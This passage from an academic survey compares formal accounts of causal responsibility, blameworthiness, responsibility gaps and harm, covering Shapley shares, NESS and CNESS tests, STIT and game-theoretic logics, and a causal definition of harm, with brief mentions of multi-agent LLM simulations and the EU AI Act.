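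This claim is mistaken. Suppose a lorry driver could stop but drives on, and a signaller can only direct him left into a wall or right into a fence. The signaller sends him left. Either of them could have prevented the lorry from hitting the wall, so each gets 0.5 of the blame for that outcome and 0 for hitting the fence. But only the driver could have prevented it from hitting *the wall or the fence*, so his share of the blame for that outcome is 1, which is more than 0.5 + 0. The proof assumes that when the values of all groups rise, every member's share rises too, but this is not true of the Shapley value. These shares seem right, so the example counts against the claimed property, not the division.

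Researchers now apply the same method to simulations in which language models play consumers, traders or users of a social network. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) divide the risk behind events such as market crashes among single actions, then add up the shares for each agent's actions. They keep efficiency, symmetry, additivity and the rule that an action which adds nothing gets nothing. They estimate the shares from random samples because even four agents acting five times each produce more than a million sets of actions. Estimates from a thousand samples came very close to the exact values. In most of the simulations, a few agents accounted for much of the risk.

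Tang and colleagues measure what an action added by replacing other actions with ones that experts have marked as safe and rerunning the simulation. The shares of blame therefore depend on what the experts consider safe. The remaining actions stay as they were, even if an agent would have reacted differently to its partners' safer behaviour. Keeping them fixed makes the calculation manageable, but the method can assign blame to a trader for selling during a panic that does not occur in the rerun.

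Other recent methods avoid rerunning every combination. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the axioms by using a continuous version of the Shapley value, which measures how the outcome changes as all the agents move gradually away from a baseline. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) records which agents' contributions support a result and divides each piece of support equally among the agents it needs. If B's contribution is enough by itself, A gets nothing for a piece of support that needs both. The resulting shares match the ordinary Shapley value only under strict conditions, such as that the order of contributions makes no difference.

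*Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) deliberately gives up efficiency. It turns the agents' Shapley values into weights for an investment portfolio. An agent that makes the results worse can have a negative value, but the portfolio cannot hold negative amounts, so the method sets negative values to 0 and the weights no longer add up to the total. This problem does not arise for Friedenberg and Halpern, because in their framework adding a member cannot lower a group's blameworthiness. Tang and colleagues keep the negative values, which identify actions that made the disaster less likely. This seems preferable for blame, since setting them to 0 would treat an agent that tried to calm a market panic the same as one that did nothing.

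## Responsibility as having caused an outcome one could have avoided causing

Dividing the group's blame among the hundred fishermen leaves each of them almost blameless. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees begin with the individual instead. On their account, a man who overfished is responsible whatever the other ninety-nine did, because he helped to kill off the fish and could have avoided doing so. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, published in *Mind* in 2012, applies this idea to "the problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for what many people bring about together. In a draft of the same paper, Braham and van Hees (2009) set three conditions for being responsible for an outcome: the agent chose autonomously, his conduct was a causal factor in the outcome, and he had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

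### The NESS test

Under the but-for test, no fisherman would be responsible, since the fish would have died out even without his catch. Braham and van Hees therefore use a test from legal theory. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré stated it in 1959, and Richard Wright developed it in the 1980s as the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). An event is a NESS cause of an outcome if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it.

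Suppose three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger. Any two of them could have lifted it, but one alone could not. So none of them is a but-for cause of the rescue, but each is a NESS cause.

In the game-theoretic version, each person chooses a strategy, and together these strategies determine the outcome. A group's choices are sufficient if they guarantee the outcome whatever everyone else chooses. A person is a causal factor if he belongs to a group whose actual choices were sufficient but would not have been without his. Ten overfishing men are enough to kill off the fish, but nine are not. Each of the hundred men belongs to many such groups of ten, so each is a causal factor.

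### Keeping out of it

For the third condition, Braham and van Hees introduce the *avoidance potential* of an action. In the draft, this is the number of situations in which the action would not be a cause of the outcome, counting only situations that could arise if everyone played rationally. An agent is responsible if his action was a cause of the outcome and some acceptable alternative had a higher avoidance potential. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* uses causal models to restate a version that compares probabilities instead, requiring the agent to have believed that another action was less likely to cause the outcome.

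On this account, an agent can be responsible for an outcome he could not have prevented. A marksman in Beckers's firing squad cannot save the prisoner by refusing to shoot, but he can avoid being one of the killers. This is the account's main strength, because when many people act together, often nobody controls the outcome, but each person usually controls his own contribution to it. He cannot excuse himself by saying that the others would have gone ahead anyway, and a judge does not have to estimate how burdensome it would have been for them all to coordinate.

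The alternative must also be one we could reasonably demand. If a carjacker threatens to kill a driver and then uses the car in a bank robbery, the driver is not responsible for the robbery, because refusing to hand over the car was not an acceptable option. A farmer who overgrazes a common pasture is responsible if he could have brought fewer cows, but not if any reduction would have left his family to starve. Braham and van Hees do not define which alternatives are acceptable and leave that to a separate moral theory.

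That theory matters a good deal, as their reply to the philosopher Philip Pettit shows. Pettit described three workers who vote on whether to give up some pay for a safety device. The pay cut goes through if a majority answers yes to each of three questions.

| Worker | Is the danger serious? | Does the device work? | Is the loss bearable? | Own view of the pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
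| B | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

The pay cut goes through although all three oppose it. Pettit concluded that the group is responsible and none of its members is. Braham and van Hees reply that each worker was a cause of the result and could have avoided being one by voting no on everything. If it is acceptable to vote against one's real beliefs, all three are responsible. If it isn't, none of them is and Pettit is right, so their account does not rule out responsibility gaps.

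The account also implies responsibility in cases where there should be none. In an example from the draft, Joan wants to go to a wedding with two friends. One has tickets for a Bob Dylan concert and the other will go to the wedding only if all three do, so Joan joins the second friend at the cinema. Braham and van Hees find it counterintuitive to hold Joan responsible for the three of them not attending together, since they were never going to do so. But their definition implies that she is responsible. Her trip to the cinema was enough to ensure that they did not all attend, so it is a NESS cause, and she could have avoided causing that outcome by going to the wedding alone. As in the marksman's case, others had already settled the outcome and she added another sufficient cause, so the definition alone cannot explain why his case is worse than hers.

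### From strategies to chains of causes

Treating strategies as causes creates another problem, which Braham and van Hees acknowledge. Suppose one man poisons a victim in the morning, and another plans to shoot the victim in the afternoon, but only if the first man has not poisoned him. The second man never fires, but the test counts his strategy as a cause of the death because it guarantees the death whatever the first man does.

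Beckers traces such errors to the form of the game. A rule that maps everyone's choices directly to the outcome corresponds to a causal model with a single equation, which cannot represent intermediate events. When Suzy and Billy both throw at the bottle, that equation makes both throws causes, even though Suzy's rock got there first. Adding variables for whose rock hits the bottle does not help if we test only for direct causes. Any set of conditions sufficient for the breakage must then include the hit by Suzy's rock, and since that hit is sufficient alone, neither throw is ever a necessary element, so the test implies that neither was a cause.

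Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, follows Wright in also counting indirect causes. A set of conditions is sufficient for an event if it guarantees the event whatever values the other variables take. A direct NESS cause of an event is a necessary element of a set sufficient for that event, and a NESS cause is connected to the event by a chain of direct NESS causes. Suzy's throw is a NESS cause of the bottle breaking because it directly caused her rock to hit the bottle, and the hit directly caused the breakage. Billy's rock never hit anything, so no chain leads from his throw to the breakage.

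This also answers an objection Halpern raised in 2014, that Wright never defined "sufficient". Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking still seem sufficient for death, which would make Claire a cause. Wright wanted to add the condition that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replied that this adds nothing, because she dies whether or not the condition holds. He expected a proper definition to need causal models, and Beckers's version does. If the model includes a variable for the poison killing Pamela, any chain from Claire to the death must pass through it. The poison did not kill her, so there is no such chain and Claire is not a cause.

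The verdict still depends on the choice of variables. In the river case, company A's 100 kilograms of pollutant exceeded the fatal amount of 80, and company B's 60 did not. If the model gives each company one variable, A's load is sufficient alone and B is not a NESS cause. If the model divides A's load into two batches of 50, one batch is not sufficient alone but is sufficient together with B's 60, so B is a cause. Halpern makes a similar point about a case of Wright's, in which two defendants discharge 15 and 13 units of effluent and 14 are enough to cause injury.

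### The counterfactual NESS definition

Following chains of direct NESS causes has an odd consequence when Suzy does not throw and Billy breaks the bottle. Suzy does not throw, so her rock does not hit the bottle, so Billy's rock does, and the bottle breaks. Each step is a direct NESS cause of the next, so Suzy's *not* throwing is a NESS cause of the breakage.

Beckers excludes such results by comparing the routes that different actions take. In his counterfactual NESS definition (CNESS), an action is a cause of an outcome if:

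1. it is a NESS cause of the outcome along some path of variables; and
2. at least one alternative action would not have been a NESS cause of that outcome along the same path, or along any path that uses only some of its variables.

The table applies this to Suzy, with Billy throwing in both cases.

| What Suzy does | Path to the breakage | Path if she had done the opposite | CNESS cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
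| Throws | Her throw, her hit, breakage | Her throw, her hit, Billy's hit, breakage | Yes |
| Does not throw | Her throw, her hit, Billy's hit, breakage | Her throw, her hit, breakage | No |

In the first row, the variable for Billy's hit is on the alternative path but not on the actual one, so Suzy made a difference to how the bottle broke. In the second row, every variable on the alternative path is also on the actual one. This definition still counts every but-for cause as a cause. It requires a cause to make some difference, but not necessarily to whether the outcome occurs.

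### Which probability comes first

Beckers also disagrees with Braham and van Hees about what the agent should have tried to avoid. They require the agent to minimize the probability of *causing* the outcome, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness depends on the probability of the outcome itself. Minimizing one probability usually minimizes the other, but Beckers constructed a case in which the two aims conflict.

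Two switches control three detonators, any of which is enough to set off a bomb. The first detonator fires if only the first switch is on, the second if only the second switch is on, and the third whenever the first switch is on. A man controls the second switch and thinks there is a 0.6 chance that his colleague will turn on the first. He turns on the second switch, his colleague leaves the first off, and the bomb explodes.

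| His choice | If the first switch is on (0.6) | If the first switch is off (0.4) | Chance of an explosion | Chance that he causes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second switch on | Explosion, not caused by him | Explosion, caused by him | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second switch off | Explosion, partly caused by him | No explosion | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The entry for leaving the second switch off while the first is on looks strange. The first and third detonators both work in that case, the first only because the second switch is off, so leaving that switch off counts as a cause of the explosion under the NESS, CNESS and Halpern-Pearl definitions.

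By turning on his switch, the man made the explosion certain but reduced his chance of causing it from 0.6 to 0.4. Braham and van Hees's condition implies that he is not responsible, which is plainly wrong. The case is contrived, since the conflict disappears if we remove the first detonator. Leaving the switch off could then never cause an explosion, and he would satisfy both conditions. But one case is enough to show that an agent should not make a disaster more likely in order to reduce his own chance of causing it.

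Still, the probability of the outcome is not enough by itself, because a marksman who is certain that the others will shoot cannot change it. Beckers therefore uses both probabilities and gives priority to the outcome's. An agent who does *a* is responsible for an outcome *o* if *a* is a CNESS cause of *o* and, by the agent's own beliefs, there was an alternative *b* for which one of the following holds:

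1. P(*o* if he does *a*) > P(*o* if he does *b*); or
2. these two probabilities are equal, and P(*a* causes *o*) > P(*b* causes *o*).

The first clause makes the man at the switch responsible for the explosion. The second makes every marksman responsible for the prisoner's death because, although the prisoner will die either way, a marksman who doesn't shoot can't be a cause of the death.

The second clause applies only when the probabilities are exactly equal, so a tiny difference between them can remove responsibility. Suppose one marksman believes that his shot will startle the others and make the prisoner very slightly more likely to survive. He fires, and his bullet helps to kill the prisoner. Holding back would have slightly raised the risk of death, so neither clause applies and he isn't responsible. Allowing a trade-off between the two probabilities would avoid this, but someone would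 then have to decide how much extra risk to others is worth accepting to avoid being a cause.

Beckers's definition omits Braham and van Hees's requirement that the alternative be acceptable. The driver who gives up his car at gunpoint is therefore responsible for the robbery if he thought surrendering the car made the robbery more likely. Beckers accepts such results because he treats responsibility as weaker than blame and leaves it to a definition of blame to account for how burdensome the alternative was.

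### Beckers's degree of responsibility

An agent who is not responsible has degree 0. For anyone else, one first finds the actions that make the outcome least likely and, among these, the action *b* that is least likely to cause it. The degree of responsibility is then:

P(*o* if he does *a*) − P(*o* if he does *b*) + α × max(0, P(*a* causes *o*) − P(*b* causes *o*))

The number α sets the weight of causing the outcome relative to making it more likely. The man at the switch has a degree of (1 − 0.6) + α × 0 = 0.4, where the second term is zero because his chance of causing the explosion fell. A marksman who is certain that the others will shoot has a degree of 0 + α × 1 = α. A lone gunman whose victim would otherwise have been safe has a degree of 1 + α, so the degree can exceed 1.

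The marksman's degree of responsibility is α whether the squad has ten members or a hundred, whereas a Shapley share shrinks as the squad grows. This fits the thought that someone who kills with others is no less a killer. The degree is also α for each fisherman who was certain that the fish were doomed. Beckers does not fix the value of α, which determines how the marksman compares with the lone gunman. The gunman is three times as responsible if α is 0.5 and eleven times if it is 0.1.

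### Objections to the Halpern-Pearl definition

Beckers could have combined his second condition with the Halpern-Pearl definition of cause, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's work suggests, but he rejects that definition because of two examples.

The first example is based on one from Halpern and Pearl. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Halpern and Pearl agreed that A's loading is not a cause of the death. Beckers changes one detail, so that C shoots if and only if B does not. The loading is now part of a cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. If A had not loaded the gun and B had tried to fire it, C would not have shot and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have saved him. This follows from the definition, but it is a poor reason to call A a cause of a death that C brought about when B never fired. Under CNESS,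 A is not a cause in either version.

The second example comes from Rosenberg and Glymour's review of Halpern's book *Actual Causality*. A gang leader orders his men to join him in a murder, and they all shoot at once. Each shot is enough to kill. If one variable represents the leader's conduct and the variables for his men always take the same value, the leader is a but-for cause and nobody else is part of a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "a morally intolerable result". Under CNESS, every man who shot is a cause.

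Halpern's emphasis on the choice of model suggests a reply to the second example. The leader both gave an order and fired a gun. If the model has a separate variable for each act, all the shots together form a cause, and each man's shot is part of it, because the victim would have lived if nobody had fired and would have died if anyone had. This reply does not help with the loaded gun, where the variables already seem to be the right ones. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could adopt Beckers's definition of cause, since their account does not depend on the Halpern-Pearl definition.

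Beckers's definition is also sensitive to the choice of variables, a fault he had earlier found in rival definitions. *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility* (Beckers 2019) describes Jones, who hates a patient and injects him with a medicine, knowing it will cause a fatal allergic reaction. Unknown to Jones, the patient was about to die from a disease that the medicine treats. Beckers thought Jones responsible and pointed out that the Halpern-Pearl definition does not count the injection as a cause of the death. The definition does count the injection as a cause if the threat comes instead from a second killer behind a curtain, who has his own variable in the model. Beckers objected that adding an intermediate event should not reverse a judgment of responsibility.

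At that time he used the plain NESS definition, which counts the injection as a cause in both cases. CNESS counts it as a cause in only one. In the model without an intermediate event, *not* injecting leads directly to the patient's death, and every variable on this direct path is also on the path through the allergic reaction. The injection therefore fails the second condition of CNESS. With the second killer in the model, the alternative path includes a new variable, so the injection is a cause again. The condition that stopped Suzy's inaction from counting as a cause has therefore brought back the problem with the injection. A modeller can avoid this problem by giving the disease its own variable, but the same remedy works for the Halpern-Pearl definition.

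### Critics and successors

Some philosophers reject the premise, shared by all these definitions, that being responsible for an outcome requires having caused it. Sartorio, in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, grants that the premise is intuitive but argues that it is mistaken. Beckers mentions a captain's responsibility for everything that happens on his ship and a parent's for a child's behaviour, but sets them aside as different kinds of responsibility. Excluding them is reasonable when defining responsibility for the consequences of an action, but a company that puts an AI system into service may have a responsibility more like the captain's.

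Hein Duijf also started from Braham and van Hees but, according to *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, he maps the possible conditions instead of defending one definition. He distinguishes seven criteria, each combining a condition on the agent's conduct with a condition on the agent's alternatives. The seven are logically distinct, but in some circumstances they reduce to three. Two judges who use different criteria may therefore agree about simpler cases without noticing the difference, yet disagree about a complicated one. Duijf also uses games to define NESS causes, so Beckers's objection about indirect causes applies to his work too.

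Other researchers have kept the games but represented the order of moves. Braham and van Hees had suggested this for the man who plans to shoot only if the victim has not been poisoned, since the test could then examine what he did instead of what he planned. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* uses such games to define two forms of responsibility, one of which concerns seeing to it that an outcome occurs. Neither form can be defined in terms of the other. The paper also formalises the responsibility gap. According to the paper, only a few earlier studies had attempted this, including one by Braham and van Hees from 2018.

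## Responsibility as the power to prevent

In a game, one can also define responsibility by whether the agent could have prevented the outcome, without first deciding what counts as a cause. This definition, called counterfactual responsibility, makes precise the principle that a person is responsible for what he has done only if he could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked that principle in 1969.

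In a one-shot game, everyone chooses one action at the same time. An agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome of such a game if:

1. the outcome occurred; and
2. the agent had an action that rules the outcome out, for every combination of actions the others might choose.

Jiang and Naumov illustrate responsibility as the power to prevent with two factories, A and B, on a river where 15 kilograms of pollutant will kill the fish. Suppose A has 20 kilograms, B has 10, and both dump their loads. A is responsible because the fish would have lived if A had held back, whatever B did. B is not responsible, because A's load was enough to kill the fish by itself. If each factory has 10 kilograms, the fish die only if both dump, so either factory could have saved them by holding back, and both are responsible.

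### Guaranteeing and failing to prevent

An older approach is based on what an agent guaranteed rather than what she could have prevented. In "seeing to it that" logic, often called STIT, an agent sees to an outcome if her choice guarantees it whatever everyone else does. Logicians later added the condition that the outcome might not have occurred, since otherwise everyone would be responsible for the fact that 1 + 1 = 2. Lorini, Longin and Mayor used this kind of logic in 2014 to study responsibility, including collective responsibility. According to *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, they also took account of what the agents know.

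A criminal case from California shows why both ideas are useful. In 2018 a four-year-old boy accidentally shot and killed his two-year-old cousin, and the police arrested the girl's grandfather for possessing a gun despite an earlier conviction and for child endangerment. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, point out that by keeping the gun he guaranteed that he was breaking the gun possession law, but nothing he did guaranteed the girl's death. If he is to blame for her death, it is because he could have prevented it by locking the gun away.

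Their model of the case has one agent with two actions, hiding the gun and leaving it exposed. Hiding it guarantees that the girl survives, while leaving it exposed may lead to her death. The grandfather is therefore to blame for her death if she dies. If she survives, there is no death to blame him for, although he took the same risk. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness would be the same in both cases.

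### What the axioms deliver

Naumov and Tao's main result is a sound and complete system of eight axioms for statements of the form "this group is to blame for that outcome". Soundness means that everything one can derive from the axioms is true in every game of this kind, so anyone who objects to an axiom has to object to the definition of blame itself. Completeness means that every statement in the system's language that is true in all these games can be derived from the axioms. One can therefore reason about blame in general without checking games one at a time. Neither property shows that the definition matches what people mean by blame.

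Under the Fairness axiom, a group that is to blame for an outcome in one play of a game is to blame for it in every play where it occurs. The axiom holds because the definition depends on whether the group had an action that would have prevented the outcome, not on which other action it chose. Suppose a gun owner can lock his gun in a safe, put it on a high shelf or leave it on the kitchen table, and only the safe rules out an accident. If a child dies, he is to blame whether he chose the shelf or the table. That seems right as a yes-or-no judgment, but most people would blame him more for choosing the table.

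Under another axiom, Monotonicity, a group is to blame for anything a smaller group within it is to blame for. If A alone could have saved the fish, then A and an uninvolved bakery are also to blame as a group. Later work, including Naumov and Tao's own, avoids this by blaming only a *minimal* group, one that could have prevented the outcome and contains no smaller group that could have.

### Gaps, and the order of decisions

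Now suppose that each factory has 20 kilograms, so that either load is enough to kill the fish. If the factories decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, and nobody is responsible when they die. Jiang and Naumov show that part of this responsibility gap disappears if A decides first and B knows what A did.

| Who dumps | Responsible if both decide at once | Responsible if A decides first | Responsible for the remaining gap |
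|---|---|---|---|
| Only B | Nobody | B | No gap remains |
| Only A | Nobody | Nobody | A |
| Both | Nobody | Nobody | A |

When B sees that A has held back, B alone determines whether the fish live, so B is responsible if it dumps. Jiang and Naumov compare this to road signs and priority rules, which establish who must decide first and so make it possible to hold one driver responsible for a crash.

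The second row of the table is hard to accept. A is the only polluter, and the fish would have lived if A had held back. But A is not counterfactually responsible, because when A made its choice, B could still have killed the fish, even though B never did.

*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* deals with such cases by adding a second form of responsibility, based on seeing to it. It uses the real example of Barry Beach, a prisoner in Montana who requested clemency. Under the rules at the time, a board could deny the request or recommend clemency to the governor, who could then grant or refuse it. If the board denies the request, it plainly keeps Beach in prison, but nobody is counterfactually responsible for this, because the governor never gets to decide and the board could not have guaranteed his release.

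Under the second form, an agent is responsible for an outcome if she could guarantee it from the start, kept that ability throughout and made the choice that removed the last chance of any other outcome. The board meets all three conditions. The governor could have guaranteed that Beach stayed in prison, by refusing clemency if the board recommended it, but he made no choice, so he fails the third. Suppose a doctor leaves a dying patient untreated for six days and cures her on the seventh. He removed the last chance of her death, but the first two conditions exclude him from responsibility for her survival because she might have died before he treated her.

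This form of responsibility also applies to A when A is the only polluter. A could guarantee from the start that the fish would die, whatever B chose afterwards, and did so by dumping.

With only two agents, who take turns and see each other's moves, at least one is responsible, in one of the two forms, for any outcome that was avoidable. The proof starts with the agent whose choice made the outcome certain. If she could guarantee it at every point, she is responsible for seeing to it. If at some point she could not, the other agent could have prevented it at that point, so he is counterfactually responsible.

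The argument fails with three agents because several others may have to act together to prevent the outcome. In 2014 the Montana legislature considered a bill that would let the governor grant clemency regardless of the board's decision. If the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then denied the request, nobody would have been responsible in either sense for keeping Beach in prison. The board would no longer count as having seen to it that he stayed there, because the legislature and the governor together could have freed him. In fact the state House of Representatives approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor granted clemency that November.

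### Blaming a group or blaming whoever left the gap

Group responsibility offers one way to close the remaining gaps. Suppose three factories, A, B and C, each have 20 kilograms to dump and decide in that order. A holds back, but B and C dump. Neither B nor C could have saved the fish alone, but after A's choice they could have done so by both holding back, so they form the minimal responsible group. Jiang and Naumov object that this spreads responsibility between B and C, who can then each blame the other. In a large group, this approach may single out nobody. If all hundred men in a group overfish and ten would be enough to kill off the fish, any 91 of them could have saved the fish together, so every set of 91 men is a minimal responsible group.

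Jiang and Naumov prefer higher-order responsibility, which asks who could have prevented the gap. If B had held back, C would have been the only one left to decide and so responsible for any harm. B is therefore second-order responsible for the death of the fish, and C is not responsible at any order. If all three factories dump, nobody is second-order responsible. B is not, because A had already killed the fish when B chose. A could not have prevented the gap alone, because B might still have dumped. But by holding back, A would have ensured that B or C was first- or second-order responsible for any harm, so A is third-order responsible.

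Organizations often work this way. If a member of a conference committee fails to review a paper assigned to him, he is responsible. If nobody assigned the paper to anyone, the chair is second-order responsible. If the chair fell ill and nobody appointed a replacement, there is a gap at the second order too, and one has to look to a higher order.

Jiang and Naumov prove that this search ends if *n* agents each act once, in a fixed order, and some combination of their actions would have been acceptable. Whenever the outcome is unacceptable, at least one agent is then responsible at order *n* or lower. Suppose that everyone before the last agent acted as in some acceptable combination. The last agent could have completed it, so he is responsible if the outcome is unacceptable. Now suppose only that everyone before the second-to-last agent acted this way. She could have ensured that either the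 outcome was acceptable or the last agent was responsible, so if neither is the case, she is responsible at order two or lower. Repeating this argument back to the first agent takes *n* steps, which gives the bound of *n*.

This is an advantage over group responsibility if an organization needs to name someone, but it is less convincing as an account of moral responsibility. B and C each dumped a fatal load, and C escapes responsibility only because B dumped first. The sole polluter in the two-factory case is only second-order responsible, which suggests that its fault was leaving nobody accountable rather than killing the fish.

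### How hard it is to find a gap

The theorem guarantees that no gap remains at order *n*, but with many agents, responsibility of such a high order may mean little in practice. A designer would want to know whether a set of rules leaves a gap at the first or second order. To check the first order, she has to determine whether *for every* unacceptable combination of actions *there is* an agent with an alternative that would have led to an acceptable result *for all* later choices by others. This question has three alternating quantifiers, and each further order adds two, so order *d* has 2*d* + 1.

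Jiang and Naumov prove that the problem is complete for the class of questions with this structure, which means that it is as hard as any of them. Computer scientists generally believe that such questions become harder with each alternation and have no efficient general solution. A program can still check a small committee by going through every case, and some large organizations may have rules simple enough to check quickly.

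*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* gives a method that takes time proportional to the size of the game tree multiplied by the length of the statement to be checked. This is less of an improvement than it seems, because the tree lists every possible course of events. If thirty agents each make one yes-or-no decision, the tree has more than a billion endings.

### Looking forward and backward through a game

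A bad outcome can also result from chance or from ignorance of what others have done. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) allow for both and define three kinds of responsibility, each of which requires the responsible group to be minimal.

- *Forward responsibility*: from the start of the game, the group has a strategy that is certain to avoid the outcome.
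- *Strategic backward responsibility*: the outcome occurred, and at some point in the actual course of events the group could have made sure of avoiding it, given what its members knew.
- *Causal backward responsibility*: the outcome occurred, and the group would have avoided it by acting differently while the others kept their strategies and chance events turned out as they did.

Suppose two people secretly choose heads or tails, and something bad happens if their choices differ. One chooses heads and the other tails. Each is causally responsible, since either could have prevented the outcome by switching. But neither knew what the other would choose, so neither is strategically responsible alone. The two are strategically responsible as a group because they could have agreed on a choice.

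Baier and colleagues prove that a group has forward responsibility exactly when it contains a strategically responsible group for every course of events that ends badly, and no smaller group does. The theorem connects the power to prevent a kind of outcome with responsibility for particular cases. Their example of bystanders at a car accident illustrates the theorem, though they draw the wrong conclusion from the example. Three victims need help, and four bystanders arrive one after another, each able to help one victim. Any three bystanders have forward responsibility for saving everyone. Suppose the first and third help, the second and fourth do not, and one victim dies.

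Baier and colleagues conclude that only the fourth bystander is strategically responsible, because she knew that the last victim depended on her. But their theorem implies that some group among the first three bystanders is also responsible. This group consists of the second and third, who could have guaranteed saving the two remaining victims when the second bystander's turn came. Baier and colleagues then divide responsibility by the Shapley value, which gives the fourth bystander 2/3 and the second and third 1/6 each. The third gets a share even though she helped, which is a serious drawback of dividing a group's responsibility among individuals in this way.

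Causal backward responsibility avoids the problem with the sole polluter. If B was never going to dump, A is responsible because the fish would have lived if A had held back. Baier and colleagues prove that this form of responsibility corresponds exactly to but-for causation when one translates a causal model into a game. In Hitchcock's story, the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, so the bodyguard is not responsible for the victim's survival. The Halpern-Pearl definition could not give this answer without a ranking of what is normal.

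The but-for test gives a less intuitive answer when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks and hers hits the bottle first. Neither could have saved the bottle alone, so the two are responsible as a group. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) notes that each gets a share of 1/2, whereas Chockler and Halpern's definition gives Billy a degree of responsibility of 0. Baier and colleagues defend the equal shares on the grounds that the Halpern-Pearl definition distinguishes the children by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed, which nobody decided. They add that we would hold two assassins equally responsible if both shot at once, whichever bullet arrived first. But the assassins may seem equally guilty because both tried to kill, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner account for that separately, through intention and blameworthiness.

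The shares are harder to defend if Billy plans to throw only if Suzy does not. Suzy throws, so Billy never does. Changing her action alone would not have saved the bottle, and neither would changing his strategy alone. The minimal group therefore again consists of both, and Billy gets half the responsibility even though he threw nothing.

### Do the newer logics answer the complaint?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner objected that the STIT logic used by Lorini, Longin and Mayor lacks the counterfactuals needed for causation. They also criticized the logic that a group led by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel had used to study the problem of many hands. They wrote that this logic could express but-for causation but not subtler cases, and that it lacked the probabilities needed to weigh one risk against another.

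Naumov and Tao's definition refers to alternatives, and they say it rests on the same principle as Halpern and Pearl's. But it concerns what an agent could have *guaranteed*, not what would have happened if she had acted differently and others had responded as they actually would. When Billy stands ready to throw, Suzy has no action that is certain to save the bottle, so under this definition she is not responsible for breaking it. The complaint about causation therefore still applies. Baier and colleagues do fix the others' strategies, which gives them real counterfactuals, but they deliberately use nothing beyond the but-for test.

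The complaint about probabilities is more damaging. Suppose the grandfather's safe had a one-in-a-million chance of failing. Locking the gun away would not then have guaranteed the girl's survival, so he would not be to blame for her death under Naumov and Tao's definition. His degree of blameworthiness under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition would hardly change.

Baier and colleagues include chance events, but they also count a group as able to prevent an outcome only if it can do so with certainty. In Chockler and Halpern's firing squad, where one of ten rifles holds a live bullet, only all ten marksmen acting together can be sure of sparing the prisoner. Each therefore has a forward responsibility of 1/10, which equals his degree of blame under Chockler and Halpern's definition. But if everyone knew that one marksman had a 0.9 chance of holding the live bullet, his degree of blame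 would rise to 0.9, while his forward responsibility would remain 1/10.

Naumov and Tao also acknowledged that their first system left out knowledge, although one can hardly blame a person for not using a strategy he did not know he had. They later published a logic of blameworthiness that includes knowledge. Cao and Naumov added degrees, which measure the sacrifice that prevention would have required rather than the probability that it would have worked.

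Mu and Najib's 2026 system comes closest to answering both complaints, because it combines strategies, probabilities and causation. The drivers at the snowy junction can therefore be responsible for failing to reduce a risk that neither could have eliminated. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had suggested combining causal models with game theory to study the responsibility of groups.

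## Harm as being caused to fall below a default

None of these definitions of responsibility or blame determines which outcomes are bad. A definition of harm would help, since people are usually blameworthy only for outcomes that harm someone. Legislators need one too. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern point out in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) that the proposal for the European Union's AI Act referred to harm over 25 times, and stakeholders told the European Commission it was important to define the word.

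### Why the simple comparison fails

Under the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Hanna (2015) defends this account in *Harm*, arguing that it has many advantages over its competitors. Ben Bradley had argued in 2012 that it faces two very serious problems.

One problem for the account is preemption. In one example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. The account therefore implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

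The account also wrongly treats failing to benefit someone as harming him. Suppose Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him.

According to de Villiers-Botha in *Harm*, Bradley considered this account the most plausible available but fatally flawed. He called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions.

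### Outcome, default and contrast

Preemption had already defeated the but-for test of causation in the case of Suzy and Billy. Beckers and his coauthors therefore start from Halpern's modified definition of cause. To a causal model they add a single variable for the whole outcome, a utility between 0 and 1 for each possible outcome, and a default utility. The utilities are usually those of the person affected. An event harms that person if:

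1. the actual outcome has a lower utility than the default; and
2. for some alternative, the event *rather than* that alternative caused the actual outcome *rather than* a better one.

As in Halpern's definition, we can hold other variables at their actual values when checking the second condition. The harm is *strict* if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to a worse outcome when no variables are held fixed.

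In Batman's case, we can hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him. He then survives without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him if the default is being alive. In Robin's case, the second condition holds, but the first fails if the default is having no clubs. If Robin were the caddy of a professional golfer who had bought him clubs every season, the default might be to receive a set, and the golfer would then harm him by keeping them. Similarly, leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in a country where nobody expects one.

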